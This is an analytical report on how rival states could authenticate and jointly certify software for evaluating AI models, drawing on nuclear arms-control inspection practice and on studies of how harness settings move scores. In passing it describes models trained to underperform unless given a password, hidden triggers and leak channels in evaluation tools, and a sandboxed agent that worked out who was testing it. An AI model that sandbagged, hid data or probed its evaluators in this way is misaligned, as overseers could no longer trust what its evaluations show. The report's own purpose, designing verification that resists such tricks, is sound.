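# Authenticating and jointly certifying the software used to evaluate AI models under an international agreement

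## What has to be trusted, and by whom

An evaluation of an AI model tests what the model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it can break into a computer network or help a novice make a pathogen. Developers run such tests on their own models, and some let government institutes and independent evaluators run them too. Under an international agreement to limit dangerous AI, however, state B or an international inspectorate would have to rely on a test of a model that belongs to a rival, state A. The test would probably take place in A's own data centre, on A's chips, with A's engineers watching. The testing software would sit beside one of A's most valuable secrets, and B would see only what the software reports. Both states therefore need to trust the software without taking each other's word for it. In arms control terms, A is the host and B, or the inspectorate, is the monitoring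 party.

No treaty in force in early December 2026 requires such a tool, and no rival states have announced that they test each other's models. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026). A few days earlier, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) had described the proposal as a notification system for incidents that threaten national security, hindered by mistrust and accusations of AI theft. Unlike mandatory testing, a channel for reporting incidents does not let anyone examine a model. The leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body that same month,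 but their call is not binding, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports. Testing each other's models is hard even for companies in the same country. Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models, according to *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Most recently, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) explores how far the two countries could cooperate on verification.

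### Leaking and skewing

The host fears that the tool will leak confidential information. A tool that questions the model is already inside the host's defences, and a hidden function in it could copy the model's weights, or record how the host's engineers run the model, and secretly send the data out with the results. The weights are the numbers that training produces, often hundreds of billions of them, and anyone who copies them has the core of the model.

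The monitoring party fears that somebody will skew the result. The host owns the building, the machines and the network, and it usually wants a low score on a test of dangerous abilities. Doctored evaluation software could mark right answers wrong, cut the model off before it finishes, or ignore the model and report a score chosen in advance.

Each side also shares the other's worry to a lesser degree. The monitoring party has its own secrets, mainly the tasks, because a host that knows them can prepare its model for them. A host may suspect that a tool its rival wrote will inflate the score and make a harmless model look dangerous.

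Arms-control engineers faced the same problem when they designed instruments for inspecting nuclear weapons. They developed the information barrier, a combination of technology and procedures that lets a measurement use secret data but releases only an agreed result. In *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, Tolk (2007) defines authentication as the process by which the monitoring party satisfies itself that the equipment works as specified and that nobody has altered it in a way that compromises the results. Tolk uses "certification" for the process by which the owner of the inspected item satisfies itself that the equipment reveals nothing sensitive. Certification includes all the authentication checks and adds tests for stray radio and acoustic signals, a search for indirect clues (a short counting time, for example, reveals a strong radiation source),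 and control over who may be alone with the equipment afterwards.

Outside arms control, "certification" usually means a declaration by an authorised body, recorded in a certificate, that a product meets written requirements. This report calls that *formal certification*, and uses *host certification* for the host's own conclusion that a tool is safe to use and does not reveal secrets. A tool can have either without the other. A host may refuse to run a tool that has a valid formal certificate, or accept one without a certificate because its own engineers have examined it in detail.

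Testing the tool is not enough for either party to trust it. Tolk warns that performance testing will not detect a "hidden switch", a feature that makes equipment behave correctly during tests and give altered results in actual use. The software equivalent is a trigger, a hidden condition that makes a tool misbehave only in chosen circumstances, such as after a certain date or when the model under test has a certain number of weights. Tests cannot reveal a trigger if they never meet its condition, however many tests are run. Tolk therefore asks that all source code be open to inspection and that designers plan for authentication from the start, keeping the system simple and modular.

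### What the tool consists of

AI evaluation is hard to keep simple because the evaluation tool includes everything between the model and the reported score, and most of it is software that evaluators did not write.

| Part | What it does | What a corrupt version could do |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks and answer key | Supply the questions, files and practice targets, and the rule for a correct answer | Reject right answers; ask questions whose answers are themselves secrets |
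| Settings | Fix the attempts per task, the time limits and the aids the model may use | Stop the model before it can finish |
| Harness | Gives tasks to the model, collects its answers and scores them | Change the score; hide data in the results |
| Testing agent, if there is one | An AI model, with software around it, that plans and carries out tests on the host's model | Explore the host's systems beyond the test; go easy on the model |
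| Outside components | Do routine jobs for the harness, such as reading files | Almost anything the harness could do, since they usually run with the same permissions |
| Inference software | Loads the weights and computes the model's answers | Copy the weights; swap in a weaker model |
| Operating system and hypervisor (the layer that keeps several operating systems apart on one machine) | Share out memory, storage and network access | Read or change the programs that run on top |
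| Graphics-card drivers and firmware | Pass the computation to the AI chips and control them | Copy weights on their way to the chip; alter the arithmetic |

Trust in any row depends on the rows beneath it. Harack, Trager and colleagues observe in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a claim made with a digital system is typically only as credible as every layer that supports it, down to the hardware and its supply chain. The lower layers are also the largest. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that Linux, a common operating system, has millions of lines of code, and that researchers found more than 1,000 security flaws in it within a few recent years despite decades of scrutiny. They add that verification is a narrower job, so its operating system could omit most drivers and all graphics menus, and that some hypervisors have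 tens of thousands of lines instead of millions.

*Source code* is the text that programmers write and read. Computers don't run it directly. For many languages, a program called a compiler translates it into a *compiled program*, a file of machine instructions that people can decipher only slowly and with special tools. A state that has reviewed the source code has therefore reviewed a different file from the one that will run beside the model. Programmers often write harnesses in languages such as Python, whose code is carried out by another program, the interpreter, but the interpreter is itself a compiled program.

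A *dependency* is an outside component that a program needs in order to work. Dependencies have their own dependencies, so adding one may bring in dozens of others, each with its own maintainers, who may be unknown to both states.

A *hash* is a short fingerprint computed from a file using a standard formula. With the widely used SHA-256 formula, it is 64 characters long regardless of the file's size. Changing a single comma gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same one. If two states compute the same hash, they can conclude that they hold the same file, but not that the file is harmless.

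To make a *digital signature*, the signer uses a secret key to compute it, usually from the file's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature shows that somebody with the secret key signed exactly this file, but that person may have stolen the key.

### An illustrative agreement

In a hypothetical example, two states agree that a model that solves at least 20% of a set of 500 hacking tasks must not be widely used without extra safeguards. The harness has 50,000 lines of its own code and uses 400 outside components. The test runs in the host's data centre, and only the pass rate leaves the building.

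The threshold is 100 tasks. Suppose the host's model solves 110 tasks, or 22%. If the tool wrongly fails 11 of those answers, it reports 99, or 19.8%, and the model falls below the threshold. A few lines of code could cause this error, either among the 50,000 or in any of the 400 components.

A tool that reports only a pass rate can leak small secrets, but it would need far too many runs to leak a large model's weights. The number of solved tasks can take 501 values, from 0 to 500, so one pass rate carries about nine bits of information. The weights of the largest models fill several terabytes, and leaking even one terabyte at nine bits a run would take almost 900 billion runs. This protection holds only if the pass rate is the tool's only output. Even then, a single bit is enough to reveal whether the model knows a particular military fact.

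### Proposals for evaluations under an agreement

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) sets three conditions for an evaluation that another state can rely on. The model tested must be the relevant one, both sides' secrets must stay safe, and the test must measure the right property. To meet the first two conditions, the paper proposes that both sides check the evaluation code and then run it in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that can prove which code it is running and hide data from the machine's owner. The chip computes a hash of the model's weights and code and signs it with its own secret key. An inspector compares this hash with that of the model in daily use. If the two match, the host has not substituted a weaker model for the test. As fallbacks, the paper proposes using a data centre that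 both sides trust, having inspectors watch the developers run the tests, or stealing the model through espionage and evaluating it elsewhere.

Baker and colleagues arrive at much the same procedure. Each party encrypts its data and gives access only to a single program that both have studied, running on specified hardware. A signature then confirms that the program produced the result. They also address the host's objection that it cannot see the rival's secret questions. The program can report only a pass or fail, which leaves little room to smuggle out data, and it can let the tests query the model without reading individual weights. To guard against compromised AI chips, they suggest repeating evaluations on separate chips that the monitoring party supplies and secures, while the host controls what information leaves them. For the monitoring devices in their wider scheme, they recommend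 designs that are simple, open-source, identical for all parties, vetted by both sides and perhaps jointly developed, and the same reasoning applies to an evaluation harness.

Harack and colleagues would make the testing infrastructure as open as possible and reward outsiders who find flaws in it. They would keep at least some test content secret so that the host cannot train its model to pass. The host reads the code before it runs and may refuse to run it. In the invented agreement, the host would read the 50,000 lines of code but not the 500 tasks. However, hacking tasks commonly contain programs of their own, so the host would be running some code that it had not read.

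Parts of this design already work among partners. Baker and colleagues describe a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute ran confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. None of the three had to defend itself against a partner with a rival government's resources. Computer security research normally assumes that the chip designer, the manufacturer or the data centre operator is honest, but a determined host government could enlist all of them. Existing protections look weak against such an opponent. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of these security features. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May 2026 meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, describes proofs from hardware inside an adversary's data centre as probably insufficient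 on their own. It adds that current versions typically cannot handle the largest models.

Secret tests could reveal a host's sensitive information even with better chips. Harack and colleagues imagine a monitoring party that includes a question about whether the host's model can recognise a certain camouflage pattern. The answer would expose a weakness in the host's army, and a pass rate could easily convey it. They suggest having the secret tests screened by reviewers from neutral states or by public programs, but somebody would have to vouch for those programs. They leave a robust solution to later work.

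A faultless tool can also return a misleading score. The host might train a model to perform poorly unless the question contains a password, another trick that Harack and colleagues consider. Or the tasks may fail to reveal what the model can do. According to MIRI's *Summary*, a digest of Scher and Thiergart's report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, AI capabilities in 2026 are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. Authentication can establish that the harness correctly counted 99 solved tasks, but it can't show whether the model could have solved 200.

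Tools that measure better are also harder to approve. Scher and Thiergart expect that effective evaluations may need to retrain the model slightly or look at its internal workings, and they foresee substantial complexity in specifying which code is approved and what the evaluators may learn. Baker and colleagues compare tests that programmers write out fully in advance with human or AI auditors who devise new tests as findings come in. An advantage of an AI auditor over a human one is that the host can have its memory wiped afterwards. But an AI auditor writes new commands during the test, so reviewers cannot read them line by line beforehand as they can with a fixed harness. The two states have to agree instead on what the auditor is allowed to do.

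## Agreeing what the tool may do and what it must withstand

A reviewer who finds a one-hour time limit in the harness cannot call it an error unless the two states have agreed on a different one. The same goes for a log file that keeps the model's answers, or a component that contacts a server to look for updates. Nobody can check what nobody has specified, so the work begins with a written specification, before either side writes or reads any code. For the invented agreement on hacking tasks, it would have to cover at least:

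- inputs: the 500 tasks, with a hash for each, and the host's model, which the tool may reach only by sending text and reading the replies
- outputs: the pass rate, in a fixed format, and nothing else
- network access: none, or a short list of addresses with a reason for each
- stored data: what the tool writes to disk, who may read it and when the tool erases it
- scoring rule: what counts as a solved task, how many attempts the model gets, and what happens when a run crashes
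- settings: the exact instructions to the model, its software aids, and its limits on time, memory and length of output

*Cybersecurity for Safeguards*, by Haddal, DeLand and colleagues, argues that designers of nuclear inspection equipment should ask which features a device must not have, as well as which it needs. It recommends removing every nonessential interface, such as Bluetooth or USB, and distrusts features that are only disabled in software, because software can enable them again. A debugging mode or an automatic updater in an evaluation harness deserves the same suspicion. The paper also warns that an insider may request a function that makes a later attack easier, and that somebody may alter the requirements document. If both states sign the hash of the final text, neither can change it unnoticed. A harmful request is harder to spot, and the paper's remedy is to tie every capability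 to a current need.

Planning for security too late can be expensive. *The Impact of Safeguards Authentication Measures on the Facility Operator* (Tolk, Merkle and Aparo, 2008) describes a plant whose builders laid long sensor cables without tamper-indicating conduit, so workers later had to fit several hundred metres of it. It would be similarly awkward to convert an evaluation harness built around detailed logs into one that releases only a single number.

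### The adversary to plan for

The specification must also state which attackers the tool must withstand. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, sometimes shares measuring equipment with the operators of the plants it inspects. Tolk and colleagues explain that when IAEA experts look for weaknesses in equipment, they assume the attacker is the plant operator, supported by the host state. *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (Tolk and Zendel, 2009) lists what this "National Level Threat" can do. The left column below gives that list, and the right column gives the software equivalents.

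| What the IAEA assumes about the attacker | Equivalent for an AI evaluation tool |
|---|---|
| Knows everything about the system except passwords and secret keys | Has read all the source code, so the tool's protection cannot depend on hidden code |
| Can probably obtain a copy of the equipment | Runs its own copy of the harness for months and rehearses tampering |
| Has a nation's computing power, and experts in cryptography and break-ins | Breaks weak keys; searches all 400 outside components for flaws |
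| May know operating-system flaws that nobody has published | Takes control of the layers beneath a faultless harness |
| Can make exact counterfeits of enclosures | Builds a machine, or a program that imitates one, that reports the expected hash |
| Has physical access to everything outside the sealed enclosures, including cables | Reads unencrypted data on disks and networks, and changes unsigned data |
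| Can measure electromagnetic emissions, for example to learn when a measurement takes place | Learns from power use or network traffic that a test has begun, and changes the model's behaviour |
| Can alter the measurement with radiation sources or shielding | Slows the machine, cuts its memory, or trains the model to give answers that fool the grader |
| Has ample time, and access to the site | Controls the data centre before, during and after the test |

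Partners who share equipment with the agency often ask why it does not trust them. Tolk and Zendel reply that, in many cases, the trust these partners want would let them alter the equipment or the data.

The IAEA counters much of this threat by sealing sensors, cables and electronics inside enclosures that show whether they have been opened. Less can be sealed in an AI evaluation, because the model normally runs on the host's own chips. Tolk and Zendel also treat any data that leaves an enclosure unencrypted as shared with the other side. By that rule, the host has a copy of every task that reaches its model as readable text on an unprotected machine. The specification should require either that tasks are protected on their way to the model or that they are not reused after one test.

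The list treats only the host as an attacker, but the monitoring party could also attack the host through the tool. As a rival government, it too has computing power, experts and knowledge of unpublished flaws. It lacks free access to the building, but it may have written the tool or tampered with a component before anyone chose it. The two states therefore need a second list with the monitoring party as the attacker.

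### Ways to leak and ways to skew

| Route | How it works | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Leak: logs | Record the model's answers, file names and error messages, along with the tasks | The monitoring party if the logs leave the building; the host if they stay |
| Leak: result files | Spare fields, extra digits or the order of entries carry hidden data | The monitoring party |
| Leak: timing | Pauses, or the length of the run, encode data | The monitoring party |
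| Leak: network calls | Update checks and crash reports carry data out | The monitoring party, or whoever runs the server at the other end |
| Skew: prompt wording | Unclear instructions lower the score; hints raise it | The host from confusion, the monitoring party from hints |
| Skew: limits on time, memory and output | Stop the model before it finishes | The host |
| Skew: sampling settings | Make the model's choice of words more random than suits it | The host |
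| Skew: answer extraction | Misses a right answer in an unexpected format, or picks the best of several guesses | The host if strict, the monitoring party if lenient |
| Skew: grader | Rejects valid solutions, or accepts shortcuts | The host if strict, the monitoring party if lenient |
| Skew: task selection | Favours tasks that the model is known to fail, or to solve | The host from failures, the monitoring party from successes |
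| Skew: triggers | Change any of the above in chosen circumstances | Whoever planted them |

Small additions to the output let a corrupt tool leak far more than the nine bits possible with a pass rate alone. If the result file also lists which of the 500 tasks the model solved, the tool can hide up to 500 bits in it, more than enough for a 256-bit encryption key. A tool that may finish at any millisecond within an hour can leak almost 22 more bits through its finishing time. Releasing only the pass rate, at a fixed time, prevents both of these extra leaks.

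A testing agent can also learn secrets from its surroundings. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) placed an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox, a sealed-off area of a computer. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who a human operator was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

### How far settings move a score

Most of the ways to skew a score are ordinary choices that every evaluator has to make, and researchers have measured the effect of many of them. Time limits have a large effect. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested 19 agents, each a model with a harness, on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks that an agent solves by typing commands on a computer. More than half of the failed attempts ran out of time. Under the standard limits, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored about 20 percentage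 points higher with the Codex harness than with the slower Terminus-2. Extending the limits 32-fold closed most of that gap, and for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini it reduced a gap of 30 points to 5.

The same limit can stop one model's runs much more often than another's. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), the session limit stopped 12.6% of a larger model's runs in one set of tests and 0.3% of a smaller model's, though the two ran on different set-ups. But a model that runs out of time would not always have succeeded with more. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) reports that 79% of unsolved runs hit a 90-minute limit, but these runs were far from complete, with average scores between 0.10 and 0.35 out of 1, depending on the model.

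Evaluators also cap the number of tokens (word fragments) that a model may read and write. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's hacking tasks only after the institute raised the cap from 10 million to 50 million tokens. It warns that a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens might solve 30% with 50 million, and so cross a risk threshold. AISI's later *More compute, more capability* measures hacking tasks by the hours they would take a skilled human, and estimates the length of task that the leading models complete 80% of the time. Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14.

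In an international test, doubling the token cap from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes on hacking tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the test, the third joint exercise that a network of government AI institutes has run to work out common methods. The UK institute (AISI), the EU's AI Office and Australia gave two open models, E and F, 119 tasks with ten attempts at each, and changed one setting at a time. AISI reports from its own results that models rarely made good use of a larger budget until about November 2025, which may explain the finding. A cap that is generous when two states sign their agreement may therefore hide dangerous abilities in models built a year later.

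The joint exercise is the closest existing trial of a shared specification, although its members are partners rather than rivals. Rewording the instructions or removing one software tool had no statistically significant effect, but changing the temperature, which sets how randomly a model chooses its words, did. Raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 cut Model E's average score on the easier tasks by about 39% but left Model F largely unaffected (the report's closing summary swaps the two models). A misprint had a larger effect than the deliberate rewording. One task's instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was actually "encrypt.py", and Seah and colleagues attribute four failures in ten attempts to this error.

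Their data also show how much the results depend on the scoring rule. On 45 of the 79 easier tasks, Model F succeeded in some of its ten attempts but not all. All 45 would count as solved if the rule required only one success, and none would if it required ten.

The machine running the test also affects the score. In *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, Segato (2026) of Anthropic ran the same model, harness and Terminal-Bench tasks under six limits on memory and processor use. The score was 6 points higher with no limit than with the strictest one, and the share of runs that failed for technical reasons fell from 5.8% to 0.5%. On one statistics task, some models first install large software packages and run out of memory before they start solving the problem, while a model that writes the mathematics from scratch can finish. On a second set of programming tasks, five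 times the memory raised the score by only about 1.5 points. Segato recommends that evaluators specify both the memory guaranteed to each task and the higher level at which the system stops it.

Graders can contain errors even after careful review. Buchanan and colleagues found defects in 28 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, which people and AI models had checked before release. One grader failed any solution that changed a database file by even a single byte, though the instructions didn't mention this condition. After repairs, pass rates on five tasks rose from 15% or less to more than 50%, and some agents' overall scores moved by up to 12 points. The ranking of the agents barely changed, but score changes still matter to states whose agreement relies on a fixed threshold.

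Errors can also arise when two correct programs are used together. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) traces 13 lost trials to harnesses that gave the agent a copy of Node (a program that runs JavaScript) different from the grader's. When an AI model does the grading, the choice of model is also a setting. In another part of the joint exercise, on fraud and leaks of personal data, two AI judges disagreed with human graders in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually more lenient.

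Open network access can raise scores. Cursor, a company that sells an AI coding tool, cut off most network access and hid the history of the code so that models could not look up existing solutions. On one set of programming tasks, this changed the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max by 9.1 points and that of the older Opus 4.6 by less than one point. A host could fairly object to a score its model reached by finding the answers online.

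When evaluators swap the whole harness, the effects vary widely. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of a set of programming tasks with one harness and 55.4% with another. It attributes such differences partly to how a harness extracts answers from the model's text and to its rules for retrying and stopping. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev) found differences of only 0 to 8 points between three harnesses running two models, although the number of tokens per solved task differed up to 40-fold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates how consistently different harnesses rank the same models, with results ranging from 0.15 on one benchmark to 0.85 on another and wide margins of error. Two states therefore can't take a correction from these papers and would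 have to measure the effect on their own tasks.

They would also need many runs, because scores vary even when nothing is changed. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* and found that a single-run score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), switching one harness option cut GPT-4o's result from 10 to 6 tasks out of 15, but repeating another model's test unchanged moved its result from 11 to 13.

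### A shorter time limit in the invented agreement

Suppose the host's model solves 104 of the 500 hacking tasks (20.8%) when it has two hours for each. The host proposes a one-hour limit, and the monitoring party accepts. Twelve of the solutions now fail to finish in time, so the tool reports 92 (18.4%) and the model falls below the 20% threshold. Losing five solutions would have been enough to put it there. Both states could review every line of the code and find no errors.

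The host could ask for a low limit without sounding evasive, since shorter tests cost less and low limits can have honest purposes. AISI kept a cap of 2.5 million tokens in one series of tests so that it could compare models over time, and said openly that the cap understates what the models can do. The host could also accept the two hours but run the test on a slower machine, which has the same effect as shortening the test. A limit in tokens would prevent this. If the states prefer a limit in hours, they need to specify a minimum speed too.

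A rule for choosing the limit is safer than a fixed number that suits today's models. Terminal-Bench's maintainers first ran the tasks in version 4.0 with far more time and memory than they expected the agents to need, then set a limit of eight hours per task, which leading models rarely reach. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would find by checking whether more computation still lets a model solve harder tasks. In the invented agreement, the states could repeat part of each test with double the limit and raise the limit for everyone if the pass rate rises.

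The specification also has to settle which later changes invalidate an old result. Terminal-Bench does this with a three-digit version number. If the tasks or limits change, the first digit goes up and evaluators must rerun the test. If only the grader changes, the second digit goes up and they regrade the stored answers. If only the documentation is corrected, the third digit goes up and the old scores stand. Under that scheme, the cut from two hours to one would have voided the 20.8% result, but the new test could still have produced 18.4%.

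## Deciding who supplies the tool and letting each side examine it

Once the two sides agree on a specification, someone has to build the tool and bring it to the data centre, and the other side will want to examine it closely first. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) compares three ways of developing equipment to measure nuclear weapons. In "inspector-driven" development, which most IAEA inspections use, the monitoring party designs and builds the equipment, and the host then has a chance to certify it. In "host-driven" development, the host designs and builds the equipment, and the monitoring party often gets only a very limited chance to examine it. In joint development, both sides work on the design, share as much of the building and testing as they can, and each keep an identical "gold copy". Engineers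 have since added a fourth option, in which each side supplies some of the parts.

| Who supplies the tool | Advantage | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Host | The host knows that the tool contains no hidden leak | The monitoring party must look for skewing in a tool that its rival built |
| Monitoring party | The monitoring party knows what the tool computes | The host runs a rival's software beside its weights |
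| Both, jointly | Each side knows the design and can object early | Somebody still has to make, store and deliver the copies |
| Both, in separate parts | Each side supplies the part it worries about most | Each side can misuse its own part |

The states could also do without a shared tool and each bring their own.

Both sides' fears have precedents. The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), which searched for banned weapons in Iraq from 1991, ran a network of video cameras that sent pictures by radio. In March 1999 the Washington Post reported that the American technicians who built the relay stations worked for US intelligence and had hidden antennas in them to intercept Iraqi military communications. According to the newspaper, UNSCOM did not know. Iraq was right to suspect the equipment, even though UNSCOM had vouched for it.

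The case of Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, shows the risk of relying on a device that somebody else built. The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed in 2020 that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970 and sold rigged machines to many governments. The machines encrypted and decrypted messages correctly, so ordinary tests would have found nothing wrong, but the two agencies could break the codes. Buying from a neutral country did not protect the customers. A monitoring party that accepted a host's harness because it worked well in trials would be in the same position.

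Joint development reduces both risks, because neither side has to accept what MacArthur and colleagues call a "black box", a part that it does not fully understand. Either side can veto the design. If the inspections are reciprocal, the host also has a reason not to abuse its position, since it will be the monitoring party next time. That incentive is weaker if only one of the states has advanced models to test. True joint development is largely untried, and MacArthur and colleagues know of one project that partly demonstrated it.

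### Who handles the tool last

Even if both sides design the tool together, they still have to decide who looks after it once it is finished. MacArthur and colleagues expect each side to insist on being the last to inspect it privately before measurement, which only one of them can be. The host could use that last inspection to skew the tool's measurements, and the monitoring party could use it to add a way to leak information. Another round of inspection would only change which side had the last chance to tamper with the tool.

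Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, call the host's examination a prime opportunity for tampering, and they built an attack to show how it might work. Their radiation detector relied on a widely used mathematics library, a collection of ready-made functions. The attack replaced two of these functions while the measuring program ran, leaving the program itself and its hash unchanged. One version waited until the hours of the inspection and then counted a random 10% of the detections twice, so that a weapon missing a tenth of its nuclear material would look complete.

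Their defence is to test the equipment before and after the host has had it. The inspectors choose a random series of settings, keep it secret, and record how the equipment responds. When they get the equipment back, they repeat the series and compare the readings. Radioactive decay is random, so the two sets never match exactly. Vavrek and colleagues therefore use a statistical test to decide whether they differ too much. The method detected both kinds of tampering they tried. They add that inspectors may also need to repeat the series before the real measurement, in case the malicious code deletes itself after the measurement.

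The comparison can be stricter for a harness. The monitoring party could have it score a secret batch of stored answers before and after the host's examination. If the grader follows fixed rules, each answer should get the same score both times, and even one difference would be suspicious. This test would still miss a trigger that activates only when the harness is run on the host's real model.

### How the United States and Russia examined each other's detectors

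The START treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, contained a detailed routine for handing over equipment. It concerned neutron detectors, which show whether an object such as a cruise missile gives off more neutrons than its surroundings. The Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission's *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment* added the routine to the treaty as Annex 15:

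1. Before the first inspection with detectors, the monitoring party handed over one of each item, apart from the radioactive source used for calibration. The host could buy the sample or just examine it.
2. The host had 30 days to say whether it would allow the equipment. Until it agreed, the monitoring party could not bring any more.
3. The monitoring party then brought one or more complete sets to the point of entry, where inspectors arrive in the country. The host had five days to examine them. It could partly take them apart, but only with the owner present and without damaging them. Afterwards the owner could check that they still worked.
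4. Up to three sets stayed there in a secure room, inside tamper-proof containers that the monitoring party supplied.
5. When inspectors arrived, they examined the containers, chose a set and had up to four hours to test it. They could use an extra set they had brought if all the containers showed signs of tampering or none of the stored sets worked.
6. At the inspection site the inspectors tested the detector again. The host's escorts then took the measurements while the inspectors watched.

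The operability test starts with two readings of background radiation, taken with the calibration source at least three metres away. They may differ by no more than 30% of their average. If they differ by more, the inspectors take a third reading, which must agree with the closer of the other two. The inspectors then place the source against the detector and take two more readings, under the same 30% limit. To find the detector's sensitivity, they subtract the average background from the average reading with the source, and divide the result by the counting time multiplied by the strength marked on the source. This sensitivity may differ from the laboratory value marked on the detector by no more than 15% of the average of the two.

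Suppose the background readings are 100 and 120, which differ by 18% of their average, and the readings with the source are 5,000 and 5,200. The averages are 110 and 5,100, so the source accounts for 4,990 counts. If the counting time multiplied by the source's strength is 12,000, the sensitivity is 0.416. The detector passes if its laboratory value is 0.45, because the gap is about 8%, but fails if that value is 0.50, because the gap is then 18%.

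A detector that passes can count neutrons, but it may still contain a hidden switch. Vavrek and colleagues note that inspectors using the similar test in New START, the treaty's successor, did little or nothing to check whether the counter's software had been tampered with. The limits would also be far too loose for an AI evaluation. In the invented agreement on hacking tasks, the inspectors might try the harness on a reference model known to solve 110 of the 500 tasks. A harness that reported 95 would pass a 15% test, even though that error would put the model below the threshold of 100.

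Other parts of the routine suit software better than they suited detectors. The owner had to be present when the host took a detector apart, because the inspectors would later use that equipment. A host can examine its own copy of a harness alone, for as long as it likes, without touching the copy that will run. It would need that time, because reading the harness's 50,000 lines in 30 days would require reviewers to cover almost 1,700 lines a day, not counting the 400 outside components.

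New START, which entered into force in February 2011, kept most of these steps. Its *Annex on Inspection Activities* cut the host's examination of newly delivered sets from five days to eight hours. It also allowed the host to supply the detectors if a joint commission of the two countries agreed; otherwise, the parties had to use the monitoring party's detectors. If the host supplied them, the inspectors would receive a sample and a description of how the equipment worked, and have 30 days to accept or refuse the sample. They could partly take the delivered sets apart and put their own seals on them.

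The routine test was weaker when the host supplied the detectors. Inspectors could check them with a neutron source at the first examination and then at most once every two years, unless the parties agreed otherwise. Between those checks, inspectors could only compare background readings, which would show that a detector was counting but give little evidence that its sensitivity was unchanged. An AI agreement should instead require more frequent tests of a tool that the host supplies.

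New START allowed 18 inspections a year, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2017). Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

### A list approved in advance

Under START, each host could refuse a model of detector. That works between two states that both want inspections to continue, but in a treaty with more than a hundred members, the same right would let any host obstruct them. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996 and has not entered into force, therefore moves disputes over equipment to an earlier stage. The rules are in Part II of its Protocol.

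All the member states, meeting as a conference, approve a list of equipment for on-site inspections, and any member can propose additions. The specifications must take account of safety and confidentiality. The treaty organisation's Technical Secretariat has custody of the permanently held equipment and maintains and calibrates it. Members may also provide equipment from the list, and are then responsible for maintaining and calibrating it. Before an inspection, the Secretariat certifies that the equipment has been properly calibrated, maintained and protected. It supplies documents and attaches seals so that the host can confirm this at the point of entry.

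The host may not restrict approved equipment that fits the inspection's mandate. It can check, with the inspectors present, that each item has its approval and certificate, and it can exclude any item that lacks them or falls outside the mandate. The check must not delay the team, which has to reach the inspection area within 36 hours of its arrival. These rules give the host a much smaller role than START did, and they don't let it reject a device because its own engineers object to what they find inside.

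For software, the approved list could include each tool's hash, so the host could check a delivered copy in minutes. A similar ban on refusing approved tools would be harder to accept. A seismometer in a desert reveals little about the host, but a harness queries an AI model, which is one of the host's most valuable secrets, and someone may find a serious flaw in the harness soon after approval. A state that gave up the right to refuse approved tools would probably want a way to suspend one on specific evidence. The test-ban treaty also has a separate procedure for certifying permanent monitoring stations.

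### Cheap devices and split supply

Norway, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States, which work together as the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership, tested a handover at the Y-12 National Security Complex, a nuclear weapons site in Tennessee. In their Data Authentication Demonstration, which ended in June 2022, one of the three non-US partners played the inspector and supplied a monitoring device, which Y-12 put through its own certification. The partners wanted to learn how the host's procedures would affect the inspectors' confidence in the data. As allies, they had no strong motive to cheat, but the site's security rules were real.

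The device was a wired version of the Chain of Custody Item Monitor, an electronic seal from Sandia National Laboratories that reports whether anyone has disturbed a container. The usual design has a radio, but Sandia's *Non-RF Chain of Custody Item Monitor (CoCIM) Development Report* describes a version without one. *CoCIM Data Authentication* (Brotz, 2019) explains that the monitor signs all its data at the source and numbers each message, so a missing message leaves a gap. Its enclosure destroys the secret key if it detects tampering. A host that opens the device to look for a hidden transmitter therefore can't use it to sign false data later, but the inspectors can't use it either, so the host needs another copy to open.

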